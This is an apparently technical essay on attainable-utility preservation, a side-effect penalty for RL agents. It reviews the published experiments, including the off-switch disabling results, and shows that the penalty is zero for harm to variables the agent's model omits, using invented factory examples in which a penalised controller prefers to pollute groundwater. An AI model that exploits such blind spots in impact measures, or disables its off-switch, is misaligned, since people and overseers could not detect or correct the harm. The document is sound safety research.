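The off-switch result was less robust because it depends on how the model represents shutdown. When Krakovna and colleagues compared the agent with one that had never acted, penalties on any change stopped it from disabling the switch, while penalties on losses alone did not, which matches the results in the Correction level. But this pattern did not hold in another level, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck in place instead of ending the episode.

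### SafeLife

Each of Turner's grid worlds has only dozens of states, few enough for the agent to store a Q-value for every state and action. In 2020, Turner and colleagues moved to SafeLife, a game with billions of states. It builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have, and a small disturbance can spread chaotically. The agent can move and create or destroy cells next to it. Because no cells appear or die on their own in the eight squares around the agent, it can also disrupt a moving pattern by approaching it.

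In three of the study's four tasks, the agent earned rewards for making grey cells in marked areas. Append-still-easy was the simplest of these, append-still had more green cells, and append-spawn had sources that produced yellow cells at random. In the fourth task, prune-still-easy, the agent earned rewards for removing red cells. None of the rewards depended on the green cells.

The side-effect score measured how much the agent disturbed those green cells by comparing their arrangement at the end of an episode with the one that would have developed if the agent had not interfered. The score was the Wasserstein distance between the two arrangements, which measures how much the cells would have to move to turn one into the other. An agent that disturbed nothing scored zero, and disturbing one green pattern typically added 4. Turner and colleagues defined the true reward to include preserving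 these patterns, so the test covered only one harm, which they had chosen in advance.

The agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps, and the researchers used what it saw to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. This one compressed each screen to a single number, which served as the reward for the only auxiliary goal. The researchers didn't assign a random reward to every state, as in the grid worlds, because the Q-values would have been far too slow to learn. A second network learned the Q-values for the auxiliary goal over a million steps. The agent then trained for 3.9 million steps on the primary reward minus the penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

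This goal is less arbitrary than the goals in the grid worlds, although nobody chose it to protect green cells. The autoencoder's number had to be useful for reconstructing the screens, which included green cells. Turner and colleagues also tried a random projection, which gives each part of a blurred screen a random weight and adds up the results. This is closer to an uninformative goal, and it usually worked less well.

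The researchers compared attainable-utility preservation mainly with PPO, a standard learning algorithm that they trained on the primary reward alone. They also compared it with DQN, another standard algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | AUP's side effects relative to PPO's | AUP's reward relative to PPO's | Side effects with a random projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 27.8% | Higher | About the same as DQN's |
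| append-still | 63% | Lower | Slightly more than AUP's |
| append-spawn | 39% | 111% | 52% of PPO's |
| prune-still-easy | About 75% | Similar | About the same as PPO's |

AUP did best on append-still-easy, the only task on which Turner and colleagues tuned their settings. The reduction in side effects on append-spawn is more impressive because they did not tune the method for that task and cells there kept changing without the agent's involvement. On prune-still-easy, however, AUP removed only a quarter of the side effects, and the random projection removed essentially none.

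A simpler penalty, applied for every cell that differed from the starting arrangement, sometimes protected the green cells better than AUP did. This penalty closely matches the hidden score when nothing else in the world is moving. It led to fewer side effects than AUP in append-still and prune-still-easy, and about as many in append-still-easy. But the agent consistently earned less reward with it, and in append-spawn usually wandered around without earning any. With AUP, the agent could still do its job, because AUP allowed changes that the agent could easily undo, such as moving a crate it could put back.

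The percentages are less precise than they look. Turner and colleagues trained the agent on small sets of randomly generated levels and tested it on the same levels. They ran AUP 18 times for each task, and the results seemed to depend on which levels the agent got. In a separate test of different settings, the default version of AUP had just over half of PPO's side effects on append-still-easy, rather than 27.8%. Side effects tended to increase when the agent trained on more levels. Even so, every version of AUP in that comparison caused fewer side effects than PPO, including when each episode used a new level.

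In the same test, performance got worse with four or eight auxiliary goals, although more goals had reduced side effects in the grid worlds. The researchers could not explain this. The goals in SafeLife may not have differed much. By the paper's description, the default autoencoder produced only one number, so every additional goal would have been that same number or a multiple of it. The agent would then have had several separately trained estimates of its ability to achieve what was effectively one goal. The test therefore can't show whether a more varied set of goals would protect more. Similar goals wouldn't explain why performance fell, though, since averaging several estimates should normally reduce noise.

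Side effects usually increased when the researchers used richer goals, which combined up to 64 numbers from the autoencoder with random weights. The Q-values for these goals were harder to learn, so the penalty may have measured the agent's abilities poorly. Raising the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more conservative, and at still higher values it stopped moving.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from preserving abilities. Once the penalty began, the AUP agent learned its main task faster than PPO had, and it finished with more reward on two of the four tasks. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have acted as a shaping reward, an extra signal that helps an agent learn. An agent that learns to work more efficiently might disturb fewer cells for that reason alone. AUP also affects only the behaviour the agent eventually learns, so the agent can still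 do serious damage during training.

In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) reviewed the field and called its initial results promising for some types of side effects, but concluded that important challenges remained. No other group appears to have published a replication of the SafeLife experiment. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted AUP's penalty for more capable agents but replaced the auxiliary goals with scores from chosen evaluators, so their experiments do not test random goals.

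### A thousand possible true rewards

In both studies, the researchers checked for specific side effects they had chosen in advance. Turner and colleagues tried a more general test in 2022, based on their theory of an agent that learns the true reward only after a delay. They reasoned that a method that does well for many different goals is more likely to protect an unknown one.

The researchers returned to Options and Damage, which were small enough for them to calculate the Q-values exactly. An agent acted for ten steps without knowing the true reward, then learned it and pursued it as well as possible. Its score was the true reward it collected in the first ten steps plus the discounted true reward it could attain afterwards. They compared an AUP agent using 20 random auxiliary goals with an ordinary agent that maximized the primary reward until it learned the true one.

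First they drew 1,000 random true rewards from the same distribution as the auxiliary goals, although the agent had not used these particular ones.

| | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Share of random rewards for which AUP did better | 78% | 49% |
| AUP's average advantage | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| AUP's median advantage | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| AUP's advantage for the intended true reward | 472 | 495 |
| AUP's advantage for the opposite of that reward | −2 | −20 |

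In Options, AUP's average advantage was about 6% of the possible total of 250. Wedging the crate usually made it harder to do well later, but AUP gave no advantage for 22% of the rewards. In Damage, AUP's advantage was close to zero, and AUP did better for only about half of the rewards.

Turner and colleagues were unsure why the two levels differed, but the pacing person may be the reason. A random reward function assigns unrelated values to each combination of the agent's position and the person's position. While the person keeps moving, the agent can't stay in the combination with the highest value. If it removes the person, it has fewer states to choose from but can stay in the best of them indefinitely. These effects could roughly cancel, so that injuring the person barely changed the agent's average ability to achieve random goals. AUP could still detect the injury, because gains and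 losses don't cancel in its penalty.

The intended true reward was much more favourable to AUP. It gave the agent 1 for being at the goal and −2 for causing the side effect. An agent that loses 2 at every step because of a permanent side effect loses 500 in total at this discount factor. AUP's advantages of 472 and 495 therefore show little more than that it avoided the side effect and the ordinary agent did not. Turner and colleagues called this unsurprising, because they had designed AUP to pass these levels.

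The opposite reward, which is more informative, rewarded the agent for causing the side effect and penalized it for being at the goal. The ordinary agent had a head start because it had already caused the side effect. But AUP fell behind by only 2 in Options and 20 in Damage, because its agent could still cause the side effect after learning that the designers wanted it. An agent that misses a reward of 2 for ten steps loses about 20. An agent that has already wedged the crate, however, can't get it out again if the designers want the reverse.

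This test covers a much wider range of true rewards than the earlier tests, but each was still a function of the model's states. The agent could distinguish all of those states, even though it didn't know which were valuable.

### What the agents could observe

The designers' omission was in the reward each time, not in the description of the world.

| Test | What the primary reward ignored | How the agent could detect it |
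|---|---|---|
| Options | A crate stuck in a corner | The state included the crate's position |
| Damage | Injury to a person | The state included the person |
| Correction | A disabled off-switch | The state showed whether shutdown was coming |
| SafeLife | Disturbed green cells | The cells appeared in the agent's observations |
| 2022 test | Whatever the true reward valued | The agent observed the full state |

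In the grid worlds, a random goal assigns unrelated rewards to the state in which the crate is free and the state in which it is stuck, so the goal distinguishes between them. The planners also had perfect models, which they could use to predict exactly which actions would leave the crate stuck. The good results in these levels therefore depend on a world model that includes everything relevant to the harm.

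SafeLife came closer to leaving something out. The agent saw a window of 25 by 25 cells around its position, and the auxiliary goal used a blurred greyscale version of the screen. A single number calculated from that image can't represent the state of every green cell, although destroying a pattern may still affect which values the number can take later. But the image did include the green cells, and the agent learned its task from the game's more detailed internal representation. Any cell the agent touched directly was also within its window.

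Turner and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody had evaluated AUP in partially observable domains, where an agent can't see the whole state. They also warned that an agent might have distant effects that don't show up in its auxiliary Q-values. Even a partially observable test would not necessarily involve an omitted variable, meaning one that the agent's model has no place to record. A robot may be unable to see a crate behind a wall, but its model can still include the crate and give probabilities for where it is.

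The review *Low impact agency* (2023) acknowledges that researchers are tempted to study simplified settings, and recommends that they state which part of the problem a solution depends on instead of assuming that part away. AUP depends, among other things, on a state description that includes whatever the agent might harm.

None of the three studies removed the harmed object from the states that the agent uses for planning and for its random goals, so their successes are evidence about unspecified values, and the protection of unmodeled values remains untested. Options could easily be adapted to test it directly. The researchers would keep the crate in the world and continue to score what happens to it, but delete its position from those states. They could also vary how strongly the crate affects the agent's movements, to see whether AUP protects the crate only when it gets in the way.

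## Can goals defined over a model's states represent what the model leaves out?

Goals defined over a model's states cannot represent what the model leaves out. If researchers deleted the crate's position from the states in Options, they would also delete it from every possible goal over those states. The crate could then affect the penalty only through something the states still record. An action that changes only an omitted variable has an AUP penalty of zero. If an agent can do a job in two ways, one with a modeled side effect and one with an unmodeled harm, the penalty can push it towards the harm.

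### Why the penalty is zero

No published work on AUP appears to state this result, but it follows from the definitions in a few lines. Write the real state of the world as (x, u), where x is everything the world model records and u is everything it omits. For each action a, the model gives the probability P(x′ | x, a) of each next modeled state. An auxiliary goal r assigns a reward to each x, so its Q-value is

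$$Q_r(x,a) = r(x) + \gamma \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,a)\, V_r(x')$$

On the right-hand side, the action appears only in the transition probabilities. Suppose that action a and the no-op lead to the same modeled states with the same probabilities. The right-hand side is then identical for both, and so are the Q-values:

$$P(\cdot \mid x,a) = P(\cdot \mid x,\varnothing) \;\Rightarrow\; \left|Q_r(x,a) - Q_r(x,\varnothing)\right| = 0 \;\text{ for every } r$$

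The AUP penalty is a sum of such differences, so it is zero too. It stays zero regardless of how many goals designers draw, which distribution they draw them from, or what value of λ they choose. Harm of any size leaves the penalty unchanged, because u does not appear in the formula. Looking further ahead doesn't help either, since acting and then waiting nine steps produces the same modeled future as waiting ten steps.

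If an action changes both x and u, its penalty reflects only the change in x. If the model records only noise, a machine that cleans waste water gets the same penalty as an equally loud one that dumps it. The same argument applies to any impact measure that designers compute from modeled transitions alone, including relative reachability and changes in POWER.

An action that only slightly changes the probabilities of modeled states has a small penalty instead of none. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the action and the no-op give to any set of next modeled states. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ, the Q-values of the action and the no-op differ by at most γδ/(1 − γ). If the action makes a modeled difference only once in a thousand times, δ is 0.001. With γ = 0.996, the difference is then at most 0.25 for any goal, while the largest possible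 Q-value is 250.

Goals defined over a model's states cannot distinguish between two real states that the model treats as one, so drawing more of them at random will not make them cover everything people might care about. Suppose a model has 100 states and omits ten yes-or-no features of the world. Each modeled state then stands for 1,024 real ones, which makes 102,400 in all. A reward function over the real world could give each of these its own number, but a goal over the model can assign at most 100 different numbers.

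Overman and Bayati, who adapted AUP's penalty for more capable agents, list three key limitations of the original: designers must compute Q-values for the auxiliary goals, they have no principled way to choose λ, and they get no formal guarantee on how often the agent will violate a safety requirement. Even with all three fixed, the penalty would still be zero for a change in a variable the model omits.

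### Rewards on actions

Auxiliary goals that reward pairs of states and actions, rather than states alone, seem to avoid this problem. Turner and colleagues allow such goals in their definition of AUP, although they used only goals over states in their experiments. A goal over pairs can give one reward for opening a valve and another for doing nothing, even if the model predicts the same next state for both, which makes the penalty nonzero.

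It is still useless as a warning. When the modeled transitions are the same, everything after the first step cancels, and only the difference between two random numbers remains:

$$\left|Q_r(x,a) - Q_r(x,\varnothing)\right| = \left|r(x,a) - r(x,\varnothing)\right|$$

If the designers draw both numbers uniformly between 0 and 1, this difference averages 1/3, whether the action switches on a lamp or empties a drum of solvent into a well. In any one draw, the lamp is as likely as the solvent to get the larger penalty, and with more goals, the two penalties converge on the same value. AUP then divides the penalty by its scaling term. At a discount factor of 0.996, the agent's ability for each goal averages at least 125, so the scaled penalty settles below 0.003.

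A goal that penalizes opening the valve would work, but its designer would have to know that the valve leads somewhere harmful, and random goals were supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. People can also supply this knowledge later. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method in which an agent can learn a penalty from human feedback, even if the penalty is its only evidence of the harm. The feedback gives the agent information about u that its states don't contain, but the researchers warn that such feedback is expensive to collect and may be biased or delayed.

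### A quiet way to pollute

Random goals can also make matters worse, as an invented example shows. Every day, a factory must dispose of a tank of waste water. If its controller does nothing, a contractor collects the waste, and the fee reduces the day's primary reward to 0.5. The controller can instead treat the waste on site, which earns 1.0 but makes the factory loud until the next day. Or it can pump the waste down a disused well, which is quiet and earns 0.9 but contaminates the groundwater.

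The world model tracks the factory's output and noise level but omits the groundwater. Output stays on target in all three cases, so they differ in the model only in noise. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the designers draw two auxiliary goals. Goal A gives a reward of 0.7 on a quiet day and 0.3 on a loud one. Goal B gives 0.2 on a quiet day and 0.6 on a loud one. The factory is quiet today.

| | Do nothing | Treat the waste | Use the well |
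|---|---|---|---|
| Noise tomorrow | Quiet | Loud | Quiet |
| Q-value for goal A | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Q-value for goal B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Penalty divided by the scale (1.4 + 0.6 = 2) | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Primary reward | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Score with λ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

An ordinary agent treats the waste, because treatment scores 1.0 and the well scores 0.9. The penalty lowers the score for treatment to 0.8, so the AUP agent uses the well and pollutes. Planning ahead doesn't change its choice, because the scaled penalties are the same on loud days.

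This happens whenever λ is above 0.5, because the well never has a penalty. Turner and colleagues' advice to start with a large λ and lower it until the agent does something useful would fail here. At the first setting, the designers would see a productive and unusually quiet factory and have no reason to lower λ.

Drawing different goals would change the penalty for noise but not the penalty for using the well. The outcome does depend on the other numbers. If using the well earned 1.1, the ordinary agent would pollute too. If the pump were loud and the treatment machine quiet, the penalty would steer an agent away from the well. So whether AUP increases or reduces unmodeled harm in practice depends on how often harmful actions also change something the model records. Some shortcuts are tempting because they don't change the measured quantities, and the penalty favours those shortcuts.

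### Where the resources come from

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a more general version of the trade-off than the factory example, where the controller had only three options. In the paper's model, people care about L attributes of the world, and more of each is better. A robot optimizes an objective that includes only some of these attributes. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

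Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimization converges, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective. This would increase its score, so the optimization could not yet have converged.

The result need not be a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable. A second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. States of the world that are too extreme in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough. Such cases typically involve diminishing returns, where each extra unit of what the robot produces is worth less to people and each further unit it takes away from something else is a greater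 loss to them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the objective, because well-being is extremely hard to measure. Total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happens when the objective includes any other pair of these attributes.

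One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is a robot that keeps constant every attribute missing from its objective, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain for people. They call this a difficult problem when the set of attributes is large and unknown. AUP and similar methods aim to solve it.

They don't consider a robot that can hold only some of the unmentioned attributes constant, but their argument extends to it. Suppose output, quiet and clean groundwater each start at 10 units and draw on a fixed total of 30. The objective mentions only output, and the robot raises it to 16. Without a penalty, the extra 6 units could come from quiet, groundwater or both, so groundwater could be anywhere between 4 and 10. If a penalty on modeled change holds quiet at 10, all 6 units must come from groundwater, which falls to 4. If the robot keeps raising output, the proof of the first theorem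 applies to groundwater as before, so groundwater falls to its minimum even though the penalty still protects quiet.

This can happen even if the robot doesn't know about groundwater, as long as it chooses plans that appear to use few resources in its model. A plan that draws on groundwater appears to use less than it does because the model leaves the groundwater out. But the extension assumes that resources are already fully used. A factory that wastes resources could raise its output by cutting waste, without taking anything from anyone.

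Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to let people revise the objective at regular intervals. They prove that this converges on the best outcome for people if the robot also keeps all unmentioned attributes constant between revisions. In their model, people can see the whole state when they revise the objective. Regular revision could therefore protect a variable that the robot's model omits, such as groundwater, but only if people monitor it themselves.

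### What AUP can promise about each part of a value

Most of what people care about depends partly on things a model records and partly on things it omits. One way to separate the two parts is to fix the omitted variables at their present values, written u₀. The true reward then splits as follows:

$$R(x,u) = R(x,u_0) + \left[R(x,u) - R(x,u_0)\right]$$

The first part is what each modeled state would be worth if nothing outside the model changed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an objective for their impact-minimizing robot in the same way. The second part, the remainder, is zero until an omitted variable changes.

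The first part is a function of x, so it is an ordinary unspecified value. Random goals may protect it, to the extent that they protect anything the model can describe. AUP guarantees no protection for the remainder. Suppose contaminated groundwater causes people a loss of 0.1 a day and never recovers. At a daily discount factor of 0.996, the losses total about 25, yet the penalty for the action that causes them is zero.

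Designers can guarantee protection only if they know the remainder is small. Suppose it never exceeds ρ in size, and that the omitted variables don't affect the modeled ones. By the same reasoning as for a similar auxiliary goal, the change in attainable true reward can exceed the change for the first part by at most 2ρ/(1 − γ), or 500ρ at this discount factor. With ρ at 0.01, an action that leaves the attainable reward from the first part unchanged could still reduce attainable true reward by up to 5 out of a possible 250. But to know ρ, the designers would need to know what they had left out and how much people cared about it.

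AUP can also preserve an agent's ability to do something that is no longer worth doing. Suppose the factory has a bottling line, and one auxiliary goal rewards the number of bottles it fills with groundwater. After the contamination, this goal still has its full attainable utility in the controller's model, because the line can fill as many bottles as before. The model includes the number of bottles filled but not whether the water is safe to drink.

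AUP's rationale is that designers will eventually correct the reward, and an omitted variable interferes with that correction too. In Turner and colleagues' 2022 model of a true reward that arrives late, the human can reveal any reward function over the states. "Keep the groundwater clean" is not a function of the factory model's states, so the human cannot communicate it. The designers would have to extend the model before they could correct the reward, and by then the well might already be contaminated.

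### When a variable can safely be left out

Every model leaves out almost everything, usually without harm. The theory of state abstraction studies when an agent can treat different states as one and still act well. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) identifies five types of abstraction, which differ in what two states must have in common before a modeler may merge them. A later paper, *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman), summarizes these results.

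| What merged states must share | Is the best plan in the smaller model also best in the full one? |
|---|---|
| Rewards and transition probabilities | Yes |
| Q-values under every policy | Yes |
| Q-values under the best policy | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes |
| The best action only | Not always |

Dropping the groundwater from the factory's model merges states where the water is clean with states where it is contaminated. For the primary reward and every random goal over output and noise, this abstraction meets even the strictest standard, because the groundwater affects neither these rewards nor any modeled transition. For the true reward, it fails the first four standards, which all require merged states to have the same best attainable value. It meets at most the last standard, which doesn't guarantee a good plan.

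Whether a modeler can safely leave out a variable therefore depends on the reward function. The standards are all defined for a known reward, but AUP is meant for cases where the true reward is unknown. Under the strictest standard, a modeler who tried to satisfy every possible reward function over the real world could not merge any states, because a random reward function gives any two real states different rewards with probability 1.

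Walsh and colleagues give an example of how much a model designed around one task can lose. An agent moves through a grid world described by four variables: two coordinates, a colour and a counter. It can also change the colour, which reduces its reward by an amount that depends on the current colour. The model needs only the two coordinates to preserve the best action and its value. It leaves out the colour, even though colour affects the rewards of some actions, because the best plan never uses those actions. In this smaller model, changing the colour looks the same as doing nothing, so AUP would not penalize it.

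*Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) relaxes the requirement that merged states match exactly, since in many environments no two situations are quite alike. If the merged states have similar enough rewards and transitions, the agent's loss stays within a bound. Similarity still depends on the reward, so clean and contaminated groundwater are identical under the factory's primary reward even though they are very different for the people who drink it.

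An omission that harms the task itself is easier to notice. *From Causal Graphs to Markovian States* (2026) proves that leaving out a necessary variable can lower the best result an agent can achieve. In the proof, the right action depends on a yes-or-no variable that the agent can't see, so the agent has to choose the same action in both cases and is sometimes wrong. *A Relative Ignorability Framework for Decision-Relevant Observability* (2025) gives the matching condition for Q-learning, which succeeds with a missing variable only if that variable makes no difference to the choice of action. In its example, an agent on a two-by-two grid with a hidden mode learns the right route when the mode has no effect, but a wrong one when one mode reverses every move.

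The factory's designers would get no such signal. The groundwater doesn't affect which action is best for the primary reward, so adding it to the model wouldn't raise the controller's score, and ordinary performance testing would support leaving it out.

### How omissions arise in practice

Outside the laboratory, values that are missing from the reward but present in the state may be less common than in the AUP experiments. Designers often leave something out of both the reward and the state because it has no bearing on the task, as with the rug in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*. The crate in Options was in the state partly because the agent had to get past it. Designers could leave a crate in another room out of the model as easily as out of the reward.

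Research on side effects uses the term "side effect" for both kinds of omission. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein define negative side effects as undesirable effects that the agent's model doesn't include. By that definition, the wedged crate would not count as a side effect, because the planner could predict it perfectly. In their earlier survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues argue that incomplete models are inevitable, because nobody can list every condition an action depends on or every indirect effect it has, and a model that came close would take too much computation to use. They mention a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing them around the house.

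Learning a model from data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, notes that some learned models keep only what is useful for the task. MuZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, plans with a model that predicts rewards, values and moves without reconstructing the agent's observations. Such a model can work well for its purpose and still omit facts that matter for safety. Wang and colleagues warn that a feature's irrelevance to reward is no evidence that it is irrelevant to safety. Models that predict whole images or scenes should retain more, but they also compress their input and can lose a hazard.

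In their survey, Wang and colleagues also distinguish the two gaps when they explain failures. They attribute a failure to the evaluation of plans when the reward or constraints omit a hazard, and to the agent's internal state when that state omits it, even if the agent's later predictions and choices are consistent with that state.

*An intelligent satellite must do nothing well* (2026) simulates an agent whose states can't distinguish a safe situation from an unsafe one. A satellite moves between viewpoints on a grid and has to stay out of a prohibited zone. It can save fuel by drifting, but drifting takes it to positions between the grid points, which its state encoding can't represent. A planner with this encoding treated the satellite as still at its last viewpoint, and the satellite entered the prohibited zone in 32.5% of episodes.

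A second agent had the same problem but received a penalty for each collision during training. Since safe and unsafe drifts looked identical, it learned to avoid drifting almost entirely. Its manoeuvres used 12.6 metres per second of velocity change, a standard measure of fuel use, compared with 3.4 for a planner that could drift and keep track of its position. The collision penalties gave the agent feedback from the world that an AUP penalty computed from the same states would not have provided.

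Hidden effects also cause trouble for language-model agents that do office work. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 on 50 tasks in a simulated company database. Assigning one more laptop to an employee, for example, might silently lower that employee's security clearance, so that another assignment then breaks a rule. When the agents saw only the direct responses from their tools, they completed 22% to 38% of the tasks, but only 2% to 8% without breaking a rule. When they also saw a log of every change in the database, the share completed without breaking a rule rose for every model, but only to between 14% and 30%.

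The direct remedy is to enlarge the model, which moves a variable from u to x. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this for the same database tasks. Its system looks for cases where the database contradicts the agent's expectations, such as a flag that changed without appearing in any tool response. It then guesses which earlier action was responsible, tests the guess in a fresh copy of the environment, and adds the rule to the agent's world model if the evidence supports it. This raised the share of tasks completed safely by 5 to 15 percentage points over the strongest competing method.

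Once the model includes a hidden effect, a random goal can depend on it and AUP can penalize it. But Gao and colleagues' system relies on two features of software. The hidden change eventually appears in a field the agent can read, and the agent can repeat a harmful action in a copy where it does no damage. There is no such copy of groundwater to test on, and contamination may go unrecorded for years if nobody has drilled a monitoring well.

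## Can an omitted variable still show up indirectly?

Harm to an omitted variable can still raise the AUP penalty if it changes something the auxiliary goals depend on. The harm may use up equipment or energy that the model tracks, or it may eventually disrupt the agent's own work. An agent that learns from the real world instead of a model can register some of these effects even when its goals are crude, and goals over raw observations don't need a list of states. These routes protect some omitted variables, but none of them works when the harm uses few tracked resources, never affects the agent and leaves no trace the agent could observe.

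### Harm that uses up something the model tracks

Large projects take time, energy, money or equipment, all of which are useful for almost any goal. Turner relied on this idea in *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), which proposed the first version of AUP. He suspected that the content of the auxiliary goals hardly matters, because power helps an agent achieve any of them. Making one paperclip leaves plenty of energy for other purposes, but turning the planet into paperclips uses up energy that nobody can get back. Even if the agent's model left out every forest and city, it would still include this loss of energy, so the penalty would be large.

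Suppose a factory's controller can drain a nearby wetland to make room for a warehouse. Its world model leaves out the wetland but tracks the factory's only excavator, which would be away for 50 days digging the drainage channel. One auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each day the excavator is at the factory. At a daily discount factor of 0.996, this goal is worth 250 if the controller does nothing and 0.996⁵⁰ × 250, or about 205, if it sends the excavator away. That 18% loss counts towards the penalty, even though the goal has nothing to do with wetlands.

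Suppose the controller could drain the same wetland by leaving a sluice gate open overnight. The model records whether the gate is open, but the controller can close it the next morning. By the reversibility bound, opening the gate changes attainable utility by at most 1 out of 250 for any goal.

| Action | Effect on the wetland | Loss for the excavator goal |
|---|---|---|
| Dig a drainage channel for 50 days | Drains it | 18% |
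| Dig harmless foundations for 50 days | None | 18% |
| Open the sluice gate overnight | Drains it | None |

The penalty depends on how much of the factory's equipment an action ties up, regardless of what the action does to the wetland. It discourages the controller from draining the wetland with a method that ties up a lot of equipment, but it discourages harmless digging that ties up as much equipment equally. It has almost no effect on draining the wetland with a method that ties up little equipment.

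Overman and Bayati say the idea behind AUP is that an action with large effects on many auxiliary goals probably has a large effect on the true objective too. Protecting an omitted variable requires the converse, that an action with a large effect on the true objective also has large effects on the auxiliary goals. The sluice gate is a counterexample to the converse, even if the original claim is usually right.

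Because AUP also penalizes gains in ability, it can sometimes penalize harm that makes the agent richer. If the controller stripped the wetland of peat and sold it, the money would make many goals easier to achieve, and the penalty would rise. Turner argued in his 2018 proposal that any departure from inaction either uses up options or adds to them. But the penalty counts added options only if the model represents them as something the agent could use later. A shortcut that earns primary reward immediately, without building up money or materials, adds no such options. Saving the same amount of money honestly would also get the same penalty as selling the peat.

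Turner considered whether an inaccurate model could lead to a large impact, and leaned towards thinking it unlikely as long as designers don't put the agent near "means of great impact". This is reasonable for a robot in an empty warehouse, but less reassuring when the designers don't know what such means would look like. For example, designers who left groundwater out of the model would think a disused well was harmless.

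Shared resources therefore offer the best protection against very large projects, but they also make it harder for the agent to do useful work. In the AXRP episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, the independent AI alignment researcher discusses asking an AI for a material that takes enormous amounts of energy to produce. An agent with an impact penalty would make as little of it as possible. Wentworth expected AUP to more or less work for telling an AI not to mess up the rest of the world, but doubted that such an AI could do anything very interesting.

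### Harm that comes back to the agent

Some harm eventually interferes with the agent's own task, and Saisubramanian and colleagues note that such side effects are relatively easy to identify. Their example is self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the road, because the cars lacked the information that edging forward would startle the birds into moving. The problem was obvious, and the developers later added that information. But a car that speeds through a puddle and soaks a pedestrian still arrives on time. Much of the research on side effects concerns harm like this, which doesn't stop the agent from completing its task.

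Suppose that contaminated groundwater does affect the factory, by forcing it to close for good after 50 days. An auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every day the factory runs. With clean groundwater, the goal is worth 1/(1 − γ). If the controller pumps waste down the well, only the first 50 days count, so the loss is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\gamma^{50}}{1-\gamma} = \frac{\gamma^{50}}{1-\gamma}$$

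The goal therefore loses a share γ⁵⁰ of its value. With the discount factor γ at 0.996, which Turner and colleagues used in their grid worlds, the goal's value falls from 250 to about 45, a loss of 82%. At 0.97, which they used in SafeLife, it falls from 33 to 26, a loss of 22%. The loss shrinks quickly as the delay gets longer.

| Days until the factory closes | Loss at γ = 0.996 | Loss at γ = 0.97 |
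|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% | 74% |
| 50 | 82% | 22% |
| 200 | 45% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 2% | Practically zero |

A controller that computes its Q-values in the incomplete world model would find no loss, because in that model the factory keeps running whether the controller uses the well or does nothing. A controller can register the loss only by learning from what actually happens.

The method of learning also matters. The simplest approach is to wait until the end, add up all the discounted rewards that followed an action, and average these totals over many trials. If the controller otherwise runs the factory as well as it can, this gives the full 82%. But Turner and colleagues used Q-learning in their grid worlds, and Q-learning doesn't wait. After each step, it moves its estimate for the latest action towards

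$$R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_R(s',a')$$

The day after the controller uses the well, the recorded state s′ is "factory running", as it would be after the no-op. Both actions therefore get the same estimate. When the factory closes 50 days later, Q-learning lowers the estimate for whatever action the controller took just before the closure, which may have been the no-op.

PPO, the algorithm used in SafeLife, normally mixes the two approaches. With that paper's discount factor of 0.97 and mixing weight of 0.95, the estimated loss would be about 2% instead of 22%, assuming the controller had rarely used the well. Fitting a new world model to the same records wouldn't help either, because running factories in that model would occasionally close for no apparent reason, whatever the controller had just done.

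One remedy is to include the controller's own past actions in the state. A factory that used its well 49 days ago would then be in a different state from one that never did, and Q-learning could connect the well with the closure. Designers could add these actions without knowing anything about groundwater. Saisubramanian and colleagues similarly note that when an agent learns from human feedback, it may be enough for it to observe the conditions that trigger a side effect, even if it can't observe the side effect itself. But with three options a day, there are about 7 × 10²³ possible 50-day histories, so the controller would need a good way to summarize its past.

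Even then, the controller could learn about the damage only from cases where it had already happened. This was easy to arrange in the grid worlds, because the level reset after every episode and the agent could cause the same side effect repeatedly. But a side effect that took 50 steps to appear would not have shown up in a 20-step episode. A factory can't reset its groundwater, but its controller could learn without further harm from the records of other factories that had already polluted theirs. This would work only if those factories had recorded both what they did and what happened much later.

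### Crude goals in a detailed world

SafeLife's one-number auxiliary goal still reduced damage to green cells. The reward was crude, but the agent learned its Q-values by playing the real game, where every green cell continued to affect its neighbours. The result therefore doesn't show that a crude description of the world is enough.

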